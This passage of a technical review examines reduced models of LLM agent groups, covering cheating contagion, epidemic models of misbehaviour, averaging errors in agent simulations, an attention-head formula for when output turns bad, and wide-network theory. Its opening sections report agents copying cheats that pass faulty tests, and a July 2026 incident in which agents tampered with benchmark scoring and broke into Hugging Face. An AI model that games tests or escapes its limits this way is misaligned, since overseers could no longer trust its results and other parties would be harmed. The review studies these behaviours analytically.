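The gap between 44 and 2 percent does not by itself prove contagion, because Vaid did not assign cheating neighbors at random, except next to the planted cheater. Neighbors may have cheated for the same reason, such as watching honest programs fail. A separate randomized experiment is more convincing. When agents saw code from six teammates, one of whom had cheated, 61 of 80 cheated too. With one warning from an honest teammate, 12 did, and with two warnings, 2 did.

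Vaid reports rates and statistical tests but fits no model of contagion, so there is no forecast to compare with the outcome. The simplest model would apply the two measured cheating rates, 44 percent for agents who could see a cheater and 2 percent for everyone else. At most six ordinary agents could see the planted cheater in the first round, so this model would predict that about 3 percent of agents cheated in that round, but 11 percent did. Some agents found the trick without an example, and the rates must have differed between rounds or networks.

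The results differed between problems. On a second problem, which the counts suggest four of the 12 networks worked on, none of the agents cheated, although a planted cheater was present. A transmission rate estimated from the first problem would have wrongly predicted an outbreak on the second.

A better model could start from single agents, as Baumann and Starnini did for shared posts when they measured the response to every possible number of contacts. Doing the same for cheating would require measurements for each problem and each number of warnings. The next section explains how much accuracy a model loses by averaging over the responses to shared posts.

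Another study did fit standard epidemic models to agents, with mixed success. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) followed the spread of alarm in a simulated evacuation. In the simplest such model, alarmed agents alarm others at a rate λ and calm down at a rate γ, so the alarmed share i changes as

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \lambda\,i(1-i) - \gamma\,i$$

Alarm spreads from a small start if λ is greater than γ, and the share of alarmed agents then settles at 1 − γ/λ. The ratio λ/γ was fairly stable between runs, but the data could not determine each rate separately. The model fit worse when agents became immune after recovering. Neither version could reproduce both phases of the episode with one pair of rates.

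*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a richer epidemic model of misbehavior, with mutation as well as contagion and recovery. An agent can recover by correcting itself, or an operator can quarantine or reset it. For populations with several language models, the paper uses a next-generation matrix. Each entry gives the number of new cases that one misbehaving agent running one language model causes among agents running another. An outbreak grows if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1.

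Such differences can be large. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while GPT-5.6 Luna usually copied the cheat. If each cheater in a population of Luna agents caused 1.8 new cases, replacing a random half of the population with agents that never copy would lower that number to about 0.9, and the outbreak would die out. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so researchers would need to measure the entries again for each task.

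All these models need a list of possible states in advance. If the only states are "honest" and "cheating", an agent that reports a faulty test and one that silently submits failing code both count as honest, although only the first alerts anyone. Agents in the cheating state also differ from each other. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, even after seeing a working example, so the idea spread rather than a fixed program.

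Agents with more freedom can also take actions that a model's states don't include. Passaro and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while trying to tamper with a benchmark's scoring. The effort led to a successful attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A two-state model fitted to the agents' earlier behavior might have predicted how many would join the tampering, but it would have had no state for breaking into another company.

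## When an average can replace the individuals

In the experiments with friendly and unfriendly ties, a model based on the group average was sometimes more accurate than one based on the actual network and sometimes less. A forecaster would like to know which model will be more accurate before running anything. Economists debated a similar question long before language models existed.

### The representative individual

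Many macroeconomic models replace millions of households with a single representative household, whose choices match everyone's combined choices. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that this simplification is unjustified and often gives wrong answers. A group of sensible individuals need not behave like one sensible individual. Even if people have the same preferences and almost the same incomes, their combined demand can have many unstable equilibria.

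A representative that fits today's data may also be wrong after a change of policy. In one of Kirman's examples, a limit on borrowing to buy shares affects only some investors, so the average investor from before the limit no longer represents the market. Operators of AI agents would have the same problem if they fitted a reduced model to a group of agents and then restricted some of them. The representative can even prefer one outcome while every person it represents prefers another. A model that correctly forecasts a group's choices may therefore not show what its members want.

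Kirman cites the economist Thomas Stoker for two cases in which a representative makes some sense. In one, everyone bases their decisions only on aggregate variables, such as the inflation rate. In the other, everyone reacts equally to a small change. For example, if every household spends 80 cents of each extra dollar, total spending depends on total income but not on who receives it. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv find that a representative who inherits the population's preferences exists only if each person's utility is linear in what they receive, which is a similarly strict condition.

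### What each agent sees

Similar conditions appear in the preprint in which Itkin re-measured the majority force. Itkin mainly proposes replacing each language-model agent with a rule that has 2 to 12 fitted parameters, then simulating the group on a laptop. Before running the simulation, Itkin predicts how the error will change with group size, mainly from what each agent sees.

To predict tomorrow's average, we can let every agent act and then average the results, or we can average today's group first and apply the reduced model to that average. Any difference between the two answers is the reduced model's error. If there is no difference, averaging first loses nothing needed for the prediction.

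Suppose that every agent sees the group's current average, g. Agent i has a value x_i, such as how much it spends, and carries over a share a of that value to the next round:

$$x_{i,t+1} = a\,x_{i,t} + f(g_t) + \text{noise}_i$$

Averaging both sides over the agents gives

$$g_{t+1} = a\,g_t + f(g_t) + \text{average noise}$$

The average now follows its own equation, and individuals affect it only through their noise. If the noise is independent across agents, its average shrinks as 1/√N, so a hundred times as many agents cuts the error to a tenth. The response f can be nonlinear because every agent receives the same input, which is Stoker's first case.

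The error behaves differently if the group consists of B communities that each see their own signal. Members of a community share the same misleading information, so adding members does not cancel it. For a straight-line response, the error settles at about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2v_1}{\pi B}}$$

where v₁ is the variance of a community's response caused by its misleading signal. The number of agents doesn't appear in this formula, so only more communities can reduce the error. A reduced model that tracks each community separately avoids it.

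On a social platform, whether an average can replace the individuals depends on the recommendation system. OASIS, a simulation of social media with up to a million agents, can show everyone the same ranking of posts or give each agent a feed based on its interests. In Itkin's fitted version, the error nearly vanished with the shared ranking but stayed constant with the interest-based feeds.

If agents see only their neighbors, the error depends on the network. Itkin's clearest example is Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents in which news of a Valentine's Day party reached 13 of them. Itkin used a DeepSeek model's decisions to fit a rule for passing on the invitation. Under this rule, the news reached an average of 11.4 agents when each had about six acquaintances, about 7 with four acquaintances, about 19 with ten, and all 25 when everyone could talk to everyone. The rule was the same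 each time, so it can't predict how many agents will hear the news without the town's real network, which Itkin didn't have.

Memory adds a further error, because today's average no longer determines tomorrow's. To measure this effect, Itkin gave DeepSeek controlled histories of earlier encounters. The current encounter closed 27 percent of the gap between the agent's attitude and its partner's. Past encounters had 47 percent as much weight as the current one, and nearly all of that came from the last few. A reduced model of such agents would have to include recent encounters, but not the full history.

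An average can also seem to have a longer memory than any individual, as Kirman notes in discussing work by the economist Marco Lippi. Suppose half the agents keep 90 percent of their last value each round and half keep 10 percent. The average falls to 50 percent of its starting value after one round and 41 percent after two. An "average agent" that keeps 50 percent each round would be at 25 percent after two. This problem doesn't arise in Itkin's derivation because every agent has the same a.

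All these errors arise in a single step, but over many steps they stay limited if the reduced model shrinks small differences and can grow exponentially if it magnifies them. With β = 1.5, each round of the equation m = tanh(βm) multiplies a small error near an even split by about 1.5, but cuts one near the stable majority at m = 0.86 to about 40 percent of its size. Forecasts that start from a nearly even split are therefore the most sensitive to small errors.

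### Why private errors may not cancel

Suppose each agent misreads the signal in its own way. In a large group, overestimates and underestimates cancel if the response is a straight line, but they don't fully cancel if it is curved, because the average output of a curved function differs from its output at the average input. This is Jensen's inequality, and Itkin calls the resulting error the Jensen bias.

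Suppose each agent works with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)), the logistic curve, where g is the signal it reads and the true signal is 1. An agent that reads the signal correctly works with probability 73.1 percent. If half the agents read 0.5 and the other half read 1.5, their probabilities are 62.2 and 81.8 percent, which average 72.0. The average reading is still 1, but the share at work is 1.1 percentage points lower than if every agent had read the signal correctly. Adding more agents would not close this gap, because the curve flattens toward the top, so reading too high raises the probability less than reading too low reduces it.

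For misreadings that average zero and have standard deviation τ, the bias m₁ (not to be confused with the collective opinion m) and the variance v₁ of one agent's response are approximately

$$m_1 \approx \tfrac{1}{2} f''(g)\,\tau^2, \qquad v_1 \approx f'(g)^2\,\tau^2$$

In a group of N agents, the random part of the error is about √(v₁/N). It shrinks to the size of the bias when

$$N^* = \frac{v_1}{m_1^2}$$

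Beyond this size, adding agents hardly improves the forecast. In the example, the slope f′ is 0.197 and the curvature f″ is −0.091. With τ = 0.5, the bias has a magnitude of about 0.011, v₁ is about 0.0097 and N* is about 75.

| Agents | Average error, in percentage points | The same without curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 75 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

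Halving the misreadings would cut the bias to a quarter and raise N* to about 300. At g = 0, the logistic curve is symmetric, so the bias disappears and N* is infinite.

N* accounts only for the randomness from misreading. If each agent then makes a yes-or-no choice, the randomness in those choices adds a variance of about 0.2 per agent. In the example, random error would then exceed the bias until the group had roughly 1,600 members. Someone who counts how many agents said yes may therefore see the error keep falling as the group grows well beyond N*.

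### How the theory did in tests

For the main test, Itkin fitted two curves to DeepSeek's decisions as a household in a simulated economy. One described how much it spent and the other whether it worked. He then built populations of up to 3,200 agents from these curves and gave them a shared signal, private misreadings or misreadings shared within communities. He had registered five predictions for each curve:

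- The error with a shared signal shrinks as 1/√N.
- The error with private misreadings does too.
- The error with community misreadings stays constant as agents are added.
- That error shrinks as 1/√B with more communities.
- Tracking each community separately repairs it.

All five held for spending, where the response was nearly a straight line, but two failed for work, where it leveled off sharply. The error from private misreadings stayed at 0.018 instead of shrinking, and going from 5 to 80 communities reduced the community error by a factor of 1.93 instead of 4.

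Itkin traced both failures to curvature. The Jensen bias calculated from the fitted work curve was 0.018, which gives an expected factor of about 2.0. N* was about 29 for work and 25,000 for spending, which explains why only the spending forecast kept improving. Although this explanation came after the results, it is fairly convincing because it has no adjustable parameters and accounts for two separate measurements.

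He repeated the test on 13 sets of decisions by models from five companies. In 12 of them, the shared signal averaged out, community misreadings did not, and tracking the communities repaired the error. In the other set, from GPT-4o mini, tracking the communities helped but missed the required factor of two. Private misreadings averaged out for some models and not for others, depending on their curvature. N* is only a rough guide to where the improvement stops. For the DeepSeek decisions with a calculated N* of 29, the simulated error leveled off at about 140 agents.

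These tests were not especially demanding. The populations consisted of fitted curves rather than live agents, and Itkin chose how their misreadings were related. Shared errors would fail to average out with almost any response curve, so the 12 successes mostly confirm the mathematics. The language models determined only the amount of curvature. The theory also comes from a preprint by one independent researcher, who tested it mostly on simulations. He acknowledges that the files cannot prove the predictions came first, because he stored the predictions and results together.

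A stricter test compares forecasts with what live agents did. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) reanalyzed 9,455 of the runs recorded by El and colleagues. The simulations still tracked every agent, but the fitted rules used different information to predict an agent's next opinion. Adding the neighbors' opinions to the group average improved predictions for individual agents in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test. It also improved forecasts of the group's average opinion on new questions by about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1, but this gain was no longer clear when the network was also new. Adding past opinions improved predictions for individuals in 15 of the 16 combinations but brought no clear gain for groups.

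For Llama 3.1 8B on political statements and new networks, the rule that included neighbors' opinions was the best of three at predicting individuals but the worst at predicting the group. Its average error for the group was 0.53, compared with 0.42 for the rule that included only the group average and 0.17 for the rule with no interaction. Itkin picked this case because it was extreme.

### A simulated economy

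EconAgent, Itkin's main example, is a simulated economy in which a GPT model plays each household and decides every month whether to work and how much to consume. The EconAgent paper reports that the simulation reproduces two regularities of real economies. Higher unemployment came with lower output (Okun's law), with a correlation of −0.918, and with lower inflation (the Phillips curve), with a correlation of −0.619.

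Itkin rebuilt the market and let each household decide by coin toss whether to work. The correlation for Okun's law was then −0.998, even stronger than with language models, because output in EconAgent is almost exactly a linear function of the number of people working. Okun's law is an accounting identity there, in effect a comparison of employment with itself, so reproducing it is not evidence that a reduced model works.

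The Phillips curve is a better test. Wages in EconAgent follow the balance between supply and demand for goods, so unemployment and inflation are related only through what households do. Itkin fitted a 12-parameter rule to the decisions of households that work more when prices rise. He didn't use the Phillips correlation in the fit, yet the simulated economy produced a correlation of −0.569 ± 0.138, close to the published −0.619. When he fitted the rule to households that don't react to prices this way, the correlation disappeared.

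The households behind the −0.569 appear to have followed a hand-written policy, however. Itkin then fitted the rule to DeepSeek's decisions, and the result depended heavily on how he had asked for them. For 100 households, the correlations were:

| | Plain description of inflation | Dramatic description of inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without reasoning | −0.43 ± 0.18 | +0.04 ± 0.21 |
| Reason before answering | −0.73 ± 0.10 | −0.66 ± 0.12 |

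With reasoning, DeepSeek came close to the published value, but related models gave −0.78 and −0.84 under the same kind of prompt. Itkin calls the exact value "a model-and-prompt fingerprint". The value also depends on the number of households. With the hand-written policy, the correlation strengthened from −0.29 with 20 households to −0.86 with 500, because averaging over more households makes a weak common reaction easier to see. A match with one published number is therefore weak evidence. The more useful result is that the Phillips curve in this economy comes from households working more when prices rise, and that asking the model to reason strengthens it.

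### Keeping the language model

Itkin's method removes the language model from the simulation, whereas *MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) keeps it and simplifies only its input. The system uses two language models. One writes a running summary of how the public is reacting to an event. The other takes this summary and a user's profile and writes that user's next post. After each batch of posts, the first model updates the summary. Each simulated user thus responds to the population as a whole, as in a mean-field model, but a text summary can hold much more information than a single number.

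Mi and colleagues compared the results with real posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. A language model sorted both the real and the simulated posts by sentiment, stance and other features. The researchers then measured the difference between the two distributions by their KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical. For Qwen2 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the scores were:

| What the simulated user sees | KL divergence |
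|---|---|
| Profile and topic only | 0.966 |
| Also recent posts | 1.277 |
| Also popular posts | 1.288 |
| Also the summary | 0.645 |
| Also the summary, after fine-tuning | 0.512 |

The paper reports the drop from 0.966 to 0.512 as a 47 percent improvement, but part of it comes from fine-tuning on Weibo data, which the first model in the table did not have. A fairer comparison is with a model fine-tuned without the summary. In a separate experiment, that model scored 0.753 and the full system scored 0.481, a 36 percent improvement. The summary also worked better than a handful of actual posts, which supports averaging, since a few posts can misrepresent what the public thinks.

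The fine-tuned model without the summary predicted the exact words of individual posts better but reproduced the population less accurately. The same mismatch between individual and group forecasts appeared in Itkin's reanalysis. Larger language models also did worse than the small one. GPT-4o mini scored 1.647 even with the summary, because its simulated users all sounded very similar.

For one rumor, the system forecast a prevalence of 0.645 at step 70, and the real figure was 0.643. This close match covers only one step of one event, and Mi and colleagues report that small errors accumulate in longer simulations. *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. If users lean even slightly toward the majority, each accurate summary strengthens that majority, so the simulation rarely reverses course without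 outside news. A summary also may not distinguish firm supporters from people who are about to switch. When the researchers added an opinion state for each active user and a numerical record of how common each state was, the KL divergence in long simulations fell from 1.249 to 0.309. Mi co-wrote this paper, so it is partly a correction by the original team.

*Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) points out that MF-LLM is given the real list of people who will post next. This reveals part of the answer, because knowing which users will speak makes it easier to guess what they will say. The paper's own system forecasts who will take part, and its KL divergence was 35 percent lower than MF-LLM's on average over five Qwen models. But it chose from a pool of users specific to each event. With an outside pool, its KL divergence for Qwen2 1.5B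 was 2.08, compared with 1.25 for MF-LLM with the real participants. A forecast made before anyone knows who will join a debate would probably be considerably less accurate than the published results.

### Whether the simulations are reliable targets

Weibo posts are at least evidence about people, but a reduced model of EconAgent or Smallville can only be as informative as the simulation it copies. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) tested how reliable such simulations are by asking Llama models to imitate a simple mathematical model of opinion change, so that the correct result was known. With the original prompts, 20 agents in a fully connected network ended up on the wrong side of the issue in 11.8 percent of updates. A rewording that did not change the meaning raised this to 44.0 percent.

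That is the largest increase among the four networks they tested. In the other three, the error rate rose from 9–16 percent to 18–26 percent. The reworded prompt was the one that turned an agent's written opinion into a number, so some of the instability came from the measurement rather than the agents' behavior. Researchers who fit a reduced model to such numbers would still have this problem, though, because they observe the agents only through that measurement.

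Newer models than the ones in that study can be just as sensitive. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 agents on a circle and let each one move forward, stay or move back after reading where the others were. Groups running GPT-5.4 mini gathered at one point in all 12 runs when they read a short numerical summary, and in none when they read a histogram. At the stronger of two settings, Claude groups gathered in every run with the histogram and in none with the summary.

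The summary leaves out some detail in the histogram, so the agents did not have quite the same information. But the GPT model also chose different moves when Ezaki and colleagues showed it two histograms with the same numbers and different labels. Groups of GPT agents differed too. With one set of labels they usually gathered only partly, and with the other they more often split into two opposed clusters. Neither set of labels brought them fully together, so it remains unclear whether presentation alone can determine if a group gathers.

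This sensitivity to prompt wording is a reason to distrust a simulation used to forecast how people will behave, but when the forecast is about AI agents, the agents are the real system and the wording of their prompts is part of it.

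## One attention head as a stand-in for a whole language model

Each unit in the reduced models so far was a whole agent, but inside a single language model the units are tokens (words or parts of words). The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and a component called the attention head already calculates an average of these vectors. The physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo used the attention head to build a reduced model that forecasts when a language model's output will switch from good to bad. This switch can come in the middle of an answer, after the reader has started to trust it.

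### What an attention head does

An attention head uses dot products to set how much each token in the text so far counts toward the choice of the next one. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions.

The head takes the dot product of the latest token's vector with the vector of every token so far, including itself. It turns the results into weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to the power of the dot product. It then averages the vectors using these weights. In the simplest case, the next token is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with that average.

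The weights follow the same rule as the noisy choices in the first section, with lower energy for better-aligned vectors. In *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, Johnson and Huo (2025) therefore treat each token as a spin and the weighted average as a magnetization. These spins can point in any direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions, whereas an Ising spin is only +1 or −1.

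A real head also multiplies the vectors by matrices learned in training. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and every layer also contains a network that transforms each token's vector separately. Johnson and Huo replace all of this with one effective head that has no learned matrices. They also group text by meaning, so that one vector, A, represents the user's neutral prompt, B represents good output and D represents bad output.

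### The tipping formula

Johnson and Huo (2025) first derived the formula in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* for a single basic head, for which it is exact. The version below comes from *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026).

At the start, the text contains only the prompt, so the weighted average is A. If A·D is larger than A·B, the first output is bad. Otherwise it is good, and the head runs again on the longer text.

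After n good outputs, the latest item is B. The prompt's weight is then proportional to e^(A·B/T), and each good output's weight is proportional to e^(B·B/T), where T is an effective temperature. The weighted average is

$$\mathbf{c} = \frac{e^{A\cdot B/T}\,A + n\,e^{B\cdot B/T}\,B}{e^{A\cdot B/T} + n\,e^{B\cdot B/T}}$$

The next output is bad if c·D is larger than c·B. Both have the same positive denominator, which cancels, leaving the condition

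$$n\,(B\cdot D - B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B/T} > (A\cdot B - A\cdot D)\,e^{A\cdot B/T}$$

The right-hand side is the prompt's pull toward good output. The left-hand side is the combined push of the good outputs toward bad output, which grows with every one of them if B·D is larger than B·B. The switch comes when the two sides are equal:

$$n^* = \frac{(A\cdot B - A\cdot D)\,e^{A\cdot B/T}}{(B\cdot D - B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B/T}}$$

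The number of good outputs before the first bad one is n*, rounded up. For a longer prompt, the numerator becomes a sum with one such term for each part. Johnson and Huo say that polite words should make almost no difference, because the vectors for those words are nearly at right angles to both B and D and so add almost nothing to the sum.

B·D can be larger than B·B, even though nothing is more similar to good output than good output itself, because dot products depend on length as well as direction. If B and D were equally long, B·D could never be larger, and a good answer would never turn bad. GPT-2 rescales its vectors to a standard length before each block processes them, so differences in length may matter less there than in the formula. Johnson and Huo reply that rescaling can shift n* but does not remove the mechanism.

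### A worked example

The 2026 paper illustrates the formula with A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). The dot products are A·B = 0.32, A·D = 0.21, B·B = 0.64 and B·D = 0.72. With T = 1,

$$n^* = \frac{0.11\,e^{0.32}}{0.08\,e^{0.64}} = 1.375\,e^{-0.32} \approx 0.998$$

which rounds up to 1. The head gives one good output and then switches. D·D is 1.06, well above B·D, so the output stays bad.

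The result is very close to the boundary. After one good output, the prompt still has 42.07 percent of the weight, and the switch happens once that share is below 42.11 percent. Tiny changes in the vectors therefore change the forecast:

| Change to the example | n* before rounding | Good outputs before the switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 1 |
| A = (0.4, −0.301) | 1.003 | 2 |
| D = (0.85, 0.5) | 2.36 | 3 |
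| D = (0.81, 0.5) | 13.3 | 14 |
| D = (0.79, 0.5) | none | never switches |

The 2025 paper on spins used vectors whose entries differ from those above by at most 0.034, and its n* was 3. The temperature also affects n*. GPT-2 divides its dot products by 8, and T = 8 would raise n* in the original example to 1.32, which rounds up to two good outputs.

The exact count is therefore unreliable when the vectors are uncertain, as they are in a real model. The prediction of whether the first output is good or bad is more reliable, because it depends only on whether A·B or A·D is larger.

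### Eighteen cases

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, two each from OpenAI, Meta and the research group EleutherAI. Models this small can run offline on an ordinary phone, where no outside filter checks their answers. Johnson and Huo asked each model three questions on which it might go wrong, such as whether the Earth is flat, and a control question about the capital of France. Excluding the control, there were 18 combinations of model and question.

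For B and D, the researchers wrote six good and six bad phrases per question and averaged their vectors in the model's second-to-last layer. Vectors from the first layer gave wrong predictions. The effective head therefore replaces only the last step of the calculation, after the real model has run nearly all its layers. The formula has no fitted parameters, but it depends on long vectors from the real model and on the researchers' choice of phrases.

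The formula was right about whether the switch was immediate or delayed in 16 of the 18 cases, compared with 13 for a rule that always predicts an immediate switch.

The paper reports a p-value of 0.0007 for the match between the vectors and the meaning of the sentences in 16 of 18 cases. This is the probability that coin flips would do at least as well, but coin flips are too weak a baseline when most switches are immediate. If each prediction had a 13-in-18 chance of being right, at least 16 would be right about 9 percent of the time. (This is a recalculation, not a figure from the paper.) Even 9 percent may be too low, because the calculation treats the cases as independent although all six models answered the same three questions.

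The formula predicts an immediate switch if the prompt plus one generated token has a larger dot product with D than with B. The token-level measure, one of the paper's two measures of the outcome, records an immediate switch under the same condition, so it can never contradict that prediction.

The sentence-level measure is more independent. Anthropic's Claude labeled 704 generated sentences as good or bad, and human labels matched in every case. Bad sentences included off-topic and degenerate ones as well as false or harmful ones. Very small models often produce off-topic or degenerate text, which may be why so many switches were immediate.

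Both misses involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat", so its vector was close to those of the bad phrases even though the sentence is true. Johnson and Huo regard this as the limit of their approximation. This would be a serious problem for a safety monitor, because corrections and refusals often contain negations and would set off false alarms.

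The 13 immediate switches also provide little evidence about most of the formula, since they depend only on whether A·D is larger than A·B. At most five cases could test the timing of a delayed switch, and in the two misses no bad sentence appeared. Even the sign of A·D − A·B was often uncertain, because the 95 percent interval included zero for many combinations when the researchers resampled their six phrases. They rely instead on consistency across the six models, which all gave the same sign for two of the questions.

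### From small models to chatbots

The step to deployed chatbots rests on a study of ChatGPT-4o by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It sent 60 high-risk prompts 20 times each and judged 53 percent of the 1,200 responses harmful. Johnson and Huo could not calculate n* for ChatGPT-4o because its internal vectors are not public. They point instead to four features of the study that are compatible with the formula:

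- Harm rates differed between topics.
- Changes in context could remove the model's resistance abruptly.
- Harmful answers tended to become more severe.
- The same prompt sometimes gave different results.

Johnson and Huo argue that each of these four properties follows from a particular part of the formula and so is not generic to language models. But uneven safety training would also make harm rates differ between topics, and random sampling would also make repeated answers differ. The study did not confirm a numerical prediction from the formula for any of the four.

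*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) also cites a second study by the same group, in which ten chatbots gave harmful responses at rates from 31 to 100 percent. Johnson and Huo take this as evidence that the mechanism persists in large systems. However, the formula did not predict any of the ten rates, and a company choosing a chatbot would care most about the differences between them.

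Johnson and Huo's best evidence from real conversations is a Stanford collection of chats from 19 people who reported psychological harm. In 207,443 chatbot messages, the odds of an undesirable message rose with the share of earlier content that was undesirable (odds ratio 4.7) and after an undesirable message from the user (2.7). Conversation length made no clear difference. Johnson and Huo say they posted these predictions in an April 2025 paper, 11 months before the collection appeared. The main text of that paper contains the formula for one head but does not spell out these comparisons.

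They also argue that the relative sizes of the effects rule out rival explanations, such as a topic simply continuing. This argument is not decisive, because one odds ratio is for a share and the other is for a yes-or-no event, so which is larger depends on the units. The analysis used labels for the messages rather than the model's vectors, so, as they acknowledge, it tests what the theory implies about behavior and not the geometry inside the model.

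### Later versions of the theory

*Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts from good to bad* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), published in *PNAS Nexus*, uses one attention head to represent a full language model, without claiming that the two are alike in detail. Johnson and Huo compare their picture to a paper plane, which helps to explain flight but cannot capture all of modern aviation. They argue that additional layers amplify the competition between good and bad output. In open models, the gap between the competing dot products grew by up to 617 times from the first layer to the second-to-last.

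Part of that growth may come from longer vectors, since dot products grow with length even if no direction changes. As a control, the fusion-fission paper compares contested questions with a question about the capital of France in Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters. The gap grew by a factor of 327 to 405 for the contested questions but only 25 for the capital of France, so depth does not simply scale every gap equally. For the flat-Earth question, the gap slightly favored the good answer in the earliest layers and the bad one later.

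Adding Pythia-12B to the original test brought the score to 19 of 21. Without two cases near the boundary, the score is 18 of 19, which is the figure Radio Santa Fe's *Crean una fórmula matemática que anticipa cuándo la inteligencia artificial puede volverse peligrosa* (2026) reports for the version published in *Patterns* in October 2026. The method can therefore run on a model with 12 billion parameters, but this test adds only three cases.

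Coverage of the *Patterns* paper, including Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, emphasizes that the order of the questions can change the answers. Radio Santa Fe describes a test in which the same questions produced only undesirable answers in one order and acceptable ones in another. The formula adds up the parts of the prompt, so their order can affect n* only indirectly, for example when an early bad answer becomes part of the model's later input.

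Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, go furthest in revising the original model, which they say involved "massive over-simplifications". Their new model has many layers, each keeping a copy of its input. The switch still happens when the prompt's share of the final vector falls to a critical value, which is again 42.11 percent for the example above. But each additional layer mixes in more of the prompt, which delays the switch.

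The length of the delay depends on how widely attention spreads. If each token attends to only a few others, the switching point hardly changes after about five layers. If attention spreads evenly, the delay grows without limit as layers are added. The count from one head can therefore be far too low for a deep model, even if the head correctly predicts whether the first output is good.

The new theory still omits the learned matrices when it calculates the switching point, and its main test on real models is again the 19 of 21. The paper also cites "independent physics work" that took up the one-head model, an analysis of GPT-2 by Bhattacharjee and Lee in *Physical Review E*. But taking up a model doesn't test its forecasts, and Johnson and Huo ran all the tests of n* described here. A more demanding test would take a recent open model with safety training and ask it questions that it usually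 answers well at first. Always predicting an immediate switch would then fail, and the formula would have to forecast how many good sentences come before the first bad one.

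## Very wide networks and the few variables that govern training

The one-head formula leaves out the matrices that a language model learns in training. A theory of very wide networks includes them, but it starts before training, when every entry is random. This makes the problem easier because the combined effect of many random numbers is predictable.

### Why a wide layer behaves like its average

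A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. If the previous layer has N neurons and the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, the sum consists of N small random terms and, for large N, follows a bell curve centered on zero. The variance of that curve, q, is then enough to describe the size of the signal in a whole layer, much as m describes a group of agents. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares infinite width to the limit in which physicists let the number of particles grow without bound.

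The result is a mean-field model, since each neuron responds to the previous layer only through q. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, give the rule for getting from one layer to the next:

$$q_{l} = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\phi\!\left(\sqrt{q_{l-1}}\,z\right)^2\right] + \sigma_b^2$$

Here φ is the fixed function, z is a random number from the standard bell curve, 𝔼 is the average over z, and σ_b² is the variance of a random constant added to each neuron's sum.

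The rule is easy to work out for ReLU, a common choice of φ that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Half of the bell curve is negative and contributes nothing, so the average is q/2. Without the random constants,

$$q_{l} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\,q_{l-1}$$

| σ_w² | Factor per layer | q after 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.95 | about 0.6% of its starting value |
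| 2 | 1 | unchanged |
| 2.1 | 1.05 | about 130 times its starting value |

A five percent error in one setting is enough to make the signal vanish or explode. The critical value σ_w² = 2 resembles β = 1 for a group of agents because both systems repeatedly multiply a small quantity by the same factor.

### How deep a network can be

Schoenholz and colleagues studied functions that level off, such as tanh, and note that their framework doesn't cover ReLU. With tanh, q soon settles at a fixed value q*, so the signal neither disappears nor explodes. But the network may still lose the difference between two inputs. When the inputs are already similar, each layer multiplies the gap between their correlation and 1 by

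$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\phi'\!\left(\sqrt{q^*}\,z\right)^2\right]$$

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If χ is below 1, all inputs look the same deep inside the network. If χ is above 1, even nearly identical inputs end up looking unrelated. The same factor applies in the other direction to the mean-square size of the gradients, the signals that determine how each weight changes in training. They vanish when χ is below 1 and explode when it is above 1. In networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, the gradients behaved as predicted, apart from deviations near the critical point that were mostly finite-size effects.

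When χ is below 1, the difference between inputs fades over a typical depth of

$$\xi = -\frac{1}{\ln \chi}$$

ξ is about 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 50 for χ = 0.98. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ, which is 57 layers for χ = 0.9 and 297 for χ = 0.98. ξ comes from the theory, but the researchers fitted the 6 to their results and could not explain it. The same value worked for both sets of images, two optimization methods and different training times.

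The theory also predicted that even a little dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training, would remove the critical point and so limit how deep a trainable network can be. In the experiments, switching off 1 percent of neurons limited trainable networks to about 100 layers.

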